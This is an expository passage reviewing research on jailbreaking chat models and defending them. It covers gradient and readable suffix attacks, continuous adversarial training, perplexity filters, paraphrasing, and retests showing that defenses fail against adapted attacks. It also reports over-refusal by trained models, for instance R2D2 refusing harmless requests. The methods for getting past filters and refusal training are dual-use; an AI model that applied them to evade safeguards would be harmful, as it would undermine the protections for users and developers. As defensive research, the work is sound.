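Embedding attacks are fast enough for developers to use in adversarial training, which for chatbots had meant running GCG thousands of times. The developers of HarmBench did this, with shortened GCG runs, to train a model called R2D2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request. They call the method continuous adversarial training, or CAT. It minimizes

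−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(yᵤ | xᵤ)

Here x is a harmful request, and δ is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer ŷ most likely, within a size limit ε. The first term makes a refusal y more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations (xᵤ, yᵤ), so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything. The full method also weights the terms and limits the first two. A variant called CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations, because its loss discourages large departures from the original model.

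Each attack in R2D2's training takes 2,570 forward and backward passes, compared with 20 in CAT. Over a full training run, Xhonneux and colleagues count about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The saving in money is smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which extends CAT, estimates that training a model of the same size costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT.

The table shows results on 40 HarmBench requests before and after training. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations out of 10.

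| Model and method | GCG success | PAIR success | Simple harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
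| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 97.5% → 90% | 8.1 → 7.5 |

Training on vectors that match no token gave substantial protection against GCG's token suffixes. The perturbations were essential, since the same CAPO training without them hardly changed GCG's success. In a preliminary test on Gemma, training with a single gradient step, much like the fast gradient sign method, worked nearly as well as ten. The protection was better than HotFlip's experiments might have suggested, since in those experiments real character flips protected a classifier better than embedding noise did.

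The loss of usefulness is easy to miss because many standard knowledge tests omit the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. When Xhonneux and colleagues added this formatting to 5,700 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, R2D2 refused 308, a CAT-trained Zephyr model refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none. R2D2 also refused the request "Tell me a story" but complied with a more polite version.

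### Rephrased requests remain a weakness

*MixAT* retested these methods with seven kinds of attack, counting the plain harmful request as one. It also measured how many of 250 harmless requests each model answered, using XSTest, a collection designed to catch models that refuse too much. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| Training | GCG success | PAIR success | At least one attack works | Harmless requests answered |
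|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 (GCG suffixes) | 0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT (embedding perturbations) | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Paraphrased requests | 55.0% | 15.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT (perturbed paraphrases) | 12.5% | 0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT protects well against suffixes but much less well against rewording, while training on paraphrases has roughly the opposite strengths. MixAT combines the two by applying the embedding perturbation to a paraphrase of the request, which moves the training attack further from the original wording than a small perturbation alone could. On three other models, at least one attack worked on 82.5% to 92.5% of requests after CAT and on 7.5% to 25% after MixAT.

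The ranking of R2D2 and CAT under PAIR depends on who ran the test. Xhonneux and colleagues report a 10% success rate against their CAT-trained Zephyr model and 40% or 60% against R2D2 (the paper's text and table differ). In the retest, PAIR did much better against CAT than against R2D2. Neither ranking is secure, given only 40 requests and PAIR's reliance on another model to rewrite them.

MixAT also reduced the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama-3-8B answered from 98.0% to 40.0%, below the 48.4% it answered after CAT. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training examples improved protection further, but raised the estimated cost on Zephyr from about $11 to $80. On both models tested, preparing all the attacks once in advance doubled the share of requests on which at least one attack worked.

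### Why do small perturbations protect against token swaps?

For the models with about 7 billion parameters, CAT's limit ε was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of a token embedding. Swapping one token for another usually changes the embedding by much more than that, and a suffix adds new vectors, so it is not obvious why the protection carries over to attacks that use real tokens.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation based on a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error under attack, whose main term is proportional to

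(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

The prompt has N examples, and the attacker can change M of them by up to ρ each. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. With everything else fixed, training with a larger ε lowers the bound.

The theorem supports the idea that training in one space can protect against attacks in another, but it does not show whether this holds for tokens. It assumes an attacker who changes the inputs continuously, and training changes the singular values as ε grows.

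The bound suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang add a penalty on the variance of the singular values. The table shows results for the original model, the model after CAT, and the model after their version, ER-CAT. The win rate is how often a judge model rated the answers above those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% → 16.4% | 76.9% → 36.7% → 65.1% |
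| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% → 7.6% | 91.0% → 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% → 15.6% | 86.7% → 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% → 2.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% → 29.7% |

CAT damages open-ended answers much more here than the multiple-choice tests suggest. ER-CAT preserves far more usefulness than CAT on Vicuna but less on Llama-3.1. Any improvement is also hard to attribute to the new penalty, because ER-CAT weighted the adversarial part of the loss at 0.1, compared with 0.5 for CAT. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the strength of the penalty had no consistent effect.

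*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how much each training example counts. Its method, WARDEN, weights an example with loss L in proportion to exp(L/c), so a smaller c concentrates training more on the hardest examples. Two examples with losses of 1 and 3 get weights of 0.12 and 0.88 if c = 1, but 0.45 and 0.55 if c = 10. WARDEN adjusts c during training.

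On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered the average success of four kinds of attack from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% for CAT. It overcorrected in one version of Llama-3-8B, which resisted every attack but answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless requests. The four attacks did not include PAIR, so these averages are little evidence of whether WARDEN fixes CAT's weakness to rewriting.

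### What the gap between vectors and tokens measures

When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the size limit on embedding attacks, the attacks broke all their trained models, including those that GCG almost never broke. Using them to compare how well models resist text attacks is therefore a poor method. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem on continuous inputs gives a reason to expect unlimited embedding attacks to succeed on practically any transformer.

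The attack used in training may be a better guide. Across versions of Gemma, its loss had a correlation of 0.99 with GCG's loss. But the reported p-value of 0.0075 suggests that this correlation is based on only four data points, all from variants of one model.

Fort measured the gap more directly, using models without refusal training. He optimized the vectors of the first a tokens in a prompt to make the model output an arbitrary string of t random tokens. The longest string that the attack could force half the time grew in proportion to the number of vectors:

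t_max = κ · a

Using only half of each vector's entries had the same effect as halving a. The table shows κ, the number of output tokens that one vector can control.

| Model | Entries per vector | κ | Entries needed per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 14.6 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.0 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 24.4 |
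| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 2,048 | 42.8 | 47.9 |

Fort describes the last column as surprisingly constant. The description fits the Pythia models, which span a 40-fold range in parameter count, but Phi-1 needs about three times as many entries as Pythia-410M. The distance between the vectors and the output also mattered less than in the token attacks on LLaMA. Placing up to 100 random tokens between them did not weaken the attack on Pythia-70M.

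He then attacked Pythia-70M with real tokens, going through the positions once and trying every token in the vocabulary at each. This took about eight input tokens for every output token, so a vector was about 200 times as powerful as a token. But a vector has 512 entries of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits, about 525 times the 15.6 bits needed to choose one of 50,304 tokens. Per bit, the token attack was therefore 2.6 times as efficient.

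A counting argument separates the effect of this extra information from the effect of a weak search. If the rest of the prompt is fixed and the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one output. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, an attacker who controls *a* tokens can write *Vᵃ* prompts, which produce at most *Vᵃ* of the *Vᵗ* possible outputs of length *t*. Even with a perfect search, the attacker therefore needs about as many input tokens as output tokens to force most random strings. One vector controls 24 output tokens, so the freedom of vectors accounts for a factor of at least 24 in the gap. A better token search could remove at most the remaining factor of about eight.

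Fort concludes that tokenization is in some sense a very powerful defense, because it takes away most of this freedom. But a jailbreak only has to make the model start complying, not force it to output a random string, and 20 tokens are often enough. The main advantage of vectors for jailbreaks is that gradient descent finds them in a few steps, while a token attack may have to test many thousands of suffixes.

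## Baseline defenses: whether discreteness helps the defender

An attacker limited to real tokens works more slowly and has much less freedom than one who can use any vector. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) asked whether this limit makes chat models easier to defend than image classifiers, where stronger attacks had broken most defenses. Soon after GCG appeared, they tested three standard kinds of defense against it: detecting attacks, altering the input before the model reads it, and adversarial training. They optimized 20-token suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

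### Filtering by perplexity

GCG suffixes are mostly gibberish, which a language model finds very improbable. A perplexity filter rejects a prompt of n tokens if

−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) > T

where T is a threshold that the defender chooses. The perplexity is the exponential of the left-hand side. If the model gives each token of an ordinary request a probability of 0.2, the request has a perplexity of 5. If it gives each suffix token a probability of 0.0001, the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. For a prompt with 20 tokens of each kind, the overall figure is only about 224. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a filter that scores the prompt in windows of ten tokens and rejects it if any window is too improbable.

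They set T at the highest value for any AdvBench request without a suffix, so the filters caught the suffixes rather than the harmful requests themselves. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco. Across five chat models, the simple filter let through at most 1% of the prompts with suffixes, and the windowed filter let through none.

The team then assumed an attacker who knows about the filter, and added low perplexity to GCG's objective. GCG couldn't optimize for both goals at once. As the weight on perplexity grew, the success rate quickly fell below that of the plain request with no suffix. Attacks on images usually handle such combined objectives easily.

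The filters also rejected ordinary prompts. On instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, the simple filter rejected 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%, with a high of 16% when Guanaco was the scoring model. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting about one ordinary prompt in ten unacceptable, and suggest checking suspicious prompts further instead of rejecting them.

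### Paraphrasing and retokenization

Another defense is to paraphrase every prompt before the chat model sees it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of the request but removes the exact tokens that a meaningless suffix depends on. The team used ChatGPT to paraphrase the prompts.

| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
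| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. It helped little on Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without the suffix. The small drop in attack success there came from ChatGPT sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by about 10%, and by 15% on Guanaco. ChatGPT sometimes answered an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, which probably explains part of the loss. The defense depends on keeping the paraphrasing model's weights private. When Jain and colleagues attacked an open paraphraser with GCG, they found an input that made it reproduce a chosen adversarial prompt exactly.

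Retokenization changes the prompt less. It keeps the text the same but splits some tokens into smaller ones, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". Models still handle ordinary text fairly well because their training data is full of misspellings and odd splits, while an attack suffix may depend on particular tokens. The team randomly skipped 40% of the merges the tokenizer would normally make.

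| Model | With suffix: normal → split tokens | Plain request: normal → split tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% → 52% | 6% → 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% → 52% | 31% → 33% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% → 78% | 78% → 73% |

Splitting tokens is a much weaker defense than paraphrasing, and it made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer plain harmful requests. Refusal training had apparently taught the model to recognize such requests mainly in their usual tokens. On ordinary prompts, the share of answers that a judge preferred to an older OpenAI model's fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco. However, an attack that the team designed to survive the splitting did little or no better than the original suffixes.

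### Why adversarial training was impractical at first

For images, adversarial training is the strongest known defense, and it is practical because one to ten gradient steps produce a useful attack for each training example. GCG needs thousands of evaluations to produce a single suffix, which can take hours. Jain and colleagues therefore trained on human-written jailbreak prompts instead of GCG suffixes. They used these prompts in a fifth of the training examples, with a refusal as the correct answer.

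The best of these runs, which continued the training of Alpaca, lowered the success rate of plain harmful requests from 95% to 89%, but that of GCG only from 96% to 95%. A harsher version, which also trained the model away from the harmful answers, left it repeating the same token for almost every prompt. Training on human jailbreaks therefore did not protect against optimized ones, but these runs provide little evidence about training on the optimized suffixes themselves.

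*HarmBench* (2024) made that training feasible by reusing old attacks. The method, R2D2, keeps a pool of 180 suffixes. At each of 500 training steps it takes eight of them, improves each with five GCG steps against the current model, and then updates the model to lower

−log(1 − p(target | prompt)) − log p(refusal | prompt)

plus an ordinary training loss that preserves usefulness. The first term makes the attacker's target sentence less likely and the second makes a refusal more likely. To keep the attacks varied, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool every 50 steps.

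R2D2 used much less computation than fresh attacks would have. A single GCG attack took 20 minutes on one processor, so 4,000 of them would have taken about 1,330 processor-hours. R2D2's whole training run took 128 processor-hours and included 20,000 GCG steps, the number in 40 attacks of the usual length.

Three versions of GCG succeeded on an average of 5.9% of requests to the trained model, R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Training helped less against attacks that reword the request. *HarmBench* reports a conversation score of 6.0 out of 10 for R2D2, against 6.5 for a comparable model, and concludes that the model kept its general performance. In the *MixAT* retest described in the previous section, however, R2D2 answered only a third of a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

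Some of the measured robustness also came from testing with a weak attack. GCG could not reach a low loss against the R2D2 model. On a Zephyr model trained to resist such suffixes, GCG failed on every request, but the hybrid of ADC and GCG succeeded on 26.5% of them. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) describes a similar pattern in models trained never to output the word "purple". Adversarial training made GCG harder to run, and in one case GCG needed a 300-token suffix and 2,300 steps.

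### Training on short suffixes

Longer suffixes make stronger attacks but take longer to produce during training. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, studied how long the training suffixes need to be. For a simplified transformer like the one in Fu and Wang's later theorem, they prove a bound on the error under attack. The part that depends on suffix length is proportional to

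M_test² / M_train⁴

where M_test is the number of inputs that the attacker perturbs and M_train the number perturbed in training. If the attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender can keep this term constant by doubling the length used in training.

They then trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes took 12 to 14 hours per model and reduced the success of suffix attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. GCG's success rate correlated strongly with √M_test / M_train on all five models. This fits the theorem but does not confirm the square root, because other ratios that rise with the attacker's suffix length and fall with the defender's would correlate too.

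Against PAIR, which rewrites the request, training on 20-token suffixes halved the success rate on Vicuna, from 84% to 42%, and cut it from 71% to 25% on Qwen2.5. Longer training suffixes brought no further improvement. So a defender who trains only against suffixes soon reaches the limit of what that can do for other attacks. (Continuous adversarial training avoids the token search altogether, but it has the same weakness to rewording.)

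### What could replace the norm limit

Someone defending an image model can promise resistance to any change of up to 8/255 per pixel. A jailbreak prompt has no original it must resemble, so a chatbot's defender needs some other limit. Jain and colleagues point out that nobody checks a chatbot's inputs by eye and that only the model's context window limits their length.

The norm limit also made image attacks comparable. Rando and colleagues note that without it there is no agreed rule for which inputs count as attacks. For example, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage may produce harmful text but reveals no new weakness.

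Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. Their attack used 513,000 model evaluations, which they estimate is five to six orders of magnitude more than an image attack needs. A limit on computation also indirectly limits the length of the suffix. Allowing a larger change to an image gives the attacker more options without adding computation per step. In text, a longer suffix multiplies the number of possible sequences, but the attacker can still test only as many as before, so the extra length may not help.

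Readability is another candidate, but it constrains the attacker only if the defender enforces it, for example with a filter that rejects text above a perplexity limit P. A sequence of n tokens with perplexity at most P has a probability of at least P⁻ⁿ. The probabilities of all sequences of that length add up to 1, so at most Pⁿ of them can pass the filter. For 20 tokens and a limit of 100, that is at most 10⁴⁰ of about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, or one in 10⁵⁰. This could still leave far too many sequences to check, and some of them may work as jailbreaks.

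### Did the filters hold up?

The case for filters depended on GCG's failure to produce readable suffixes. Jain and colleagues acknowledged this risk, writing that text optimizers might or might not improve rapidly, and that better ones would put language models back in the same situation as image classifiers.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, retested filters with attacks they had adapted to each one. They argue that the low success rates in the 2023 tests created "a false sense of security". Their own filter estimates each token's probability without a neural network, using how often the token follows the previous one in a trillion tokens of text. It scores windows of eight tokens, and they set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes.

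The filter stopped nearly all unadapted GCG suffixes. Averaged over ten models, GCG succeeded on 28% of requests without the filter, and an adapted version succeeded on 24% with it. The random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which uses a handwritten prompt, fell from 89% without the filter to 82% with it. Both methods normally produce gibberish, but under the filter they still succeeded more often than three attacks designed to produce readable text, which reached 10% to 19%.

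On Llama-2-7B, the team also compared filters using random search and 50 requests.

| Filter | Attack success rate | Computation compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1× |
| Token-pair counts | 62% | 1.5× |
| The chat model's own perplexity, in windows | 62% | 6.8× |

The filters reduced success, but the one Jain's team used mostly increased the compute needed for attacks. Boreiko and colleagues see this as a disadvantage, since a model can look robust simply because researchers lack the compute to attack it properly.

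The two studies disagree less than it seems, because their filters used very different thresholds. The 2023 filters rejected 6% to 9% of ordinary instructions, while the newer filter rejected 0.1% of ordinary text. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their filter to reject 5%, random search had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. A filter can be effective if the defender is willing to reject that much ordinary text.

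Rejection rates also vary by language. When Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 HarmBench requests, their filter, built on mostly English text, rejected 0.3% of them in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. The requests were harmful, but the filter doesn't test for harmful content, so ordinary prompts in those languages would probably be rejected at similar rates.

### Readability against success

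A search that must also produce readable text has fewer useful swaps to choose from at each step. GCG has particular trouble because its gradient estimates only how a token affects the target sentence, so it shortlists tokens without regard to whether they fit their neighbors. Attacks that instead have a language model rewrite the whole request produce fluent text, but they have little control over individual tokens, and the rewriting can make the request harmless.

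Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid both problems with *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (GCD). Like GCG, GCD tests candidate tokens by computing their exact effect on the loss. But its candidates come from a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks using the text on both sides, so they tend to fit the surrounding text. GCD needs the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

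The comparison used 48 requests, HarmBench's classifier and a perplexity filter that rejects 10% of ordinary prompts. AutoDAN is an older attack that also produces readable text.

| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | AutoDAN, with or without filter | GCD, with or without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8% | 0% | 91.7% | 97.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.1% | 0% | 95.8% | 100% |
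| Llama-3-70B | 4.2% | 0% | 0% | 70.8% |

The filter cut the success rates of both gradient attacks, GCG and GBDA, to 0% on every model but did not affect GCD's. AutoDAN shows the older trade-off, since its readable prompts worked on the two easier models but failed on both Llama models. In a separate test with Llama Guard screening the prompts, GCG and GBDA again had 0% success, while a version of GCD adapted to that defense succeeded between 64.6% and 97.9% of the time.

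GCD's lead over GCG without a filter is less reliable. Turbal and colleagues limited every attack to an hour and compressed the target models to 4-bit numbers, which seems to hurt GCG badly. Its success rate on Llama-3-8B was 0% with compression and 25% without. GCD also optimized 80 tokens and used other models to choose the best of several finished prompts. None of this affects the comparison of each attack with and without the filter, which is the result that matters for defenders. Readable jailbreaks are common enough for a search to find, so GCG failed against perplexity filters because of the limits of its own search.

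### Gradient attacks against recent defenses

By 2025, many developers of defenses were reporting attack success rates near zero. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of these defenses with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defenses included special prompts, adversarial training, filters and hidden checks. Several covered both jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside data take over a model.

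Gradient search played a small part in this. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks "still unreliable" and generally recommend methods that work directly with text. They ran GCG against only one of the 12 defenses, an optimized prompt that tells the model to resist jailbreaks. GCG succeeded 96% of the time there, and reinforcement learning 98%. Reinforcement learning, searches guided by language models, or people broke the other 11. On a selected set of tasks, human attackers succeeded every time and the automated search 69% of the time. The human result combines attempts by more than 500 competition entrants, so it doesn't mean that a typical person beats the search.

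The study shows that a defense can fail without any gradient attack, but not how gradient attacks would have done on the 11 defenses where the team didn't try them. Other experiments tested gradient attacks on two of these. Against circuit breakers, reinforcement learning reached a 100% success rate on HarmBench requests, while the REINFORCE version of GCG had reached 23% with the usual opening and 48% with an adapted one. Against Meta-SecAlign, a prompt-injection defense, language-model-guided search reached 96%, and the gradient optimizers that AI agents designed in *Claudini* succeeded in all 50 of their tests on its 70-billion-parameter version. The methods can't be ranked from these figures because the tasks and budgets differed, but gradient search can evidently still break some recent defenses.

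The retest also bears on whether a defense offers protection if it only makes attacks require more computation. Jain and colleagues thought such a defense has value if the increase is large. Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense that a group of processors can break in 24 hours is not secure the way encryption is, because breaking encryption would take more computation than anyone has. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different attackers. The extra computation may deter someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot, but not a well-funded group that needs only one working prompt.

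High computing demands also keep outsiders from checking a defense. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that researchers eventually broke more than 50 published image defenses. It predicts that this is unlikely to happen again for language models because many researchers will lack the computing resources or the incentive. A weak defense may therefore keep its reputation longer than it would have with images.
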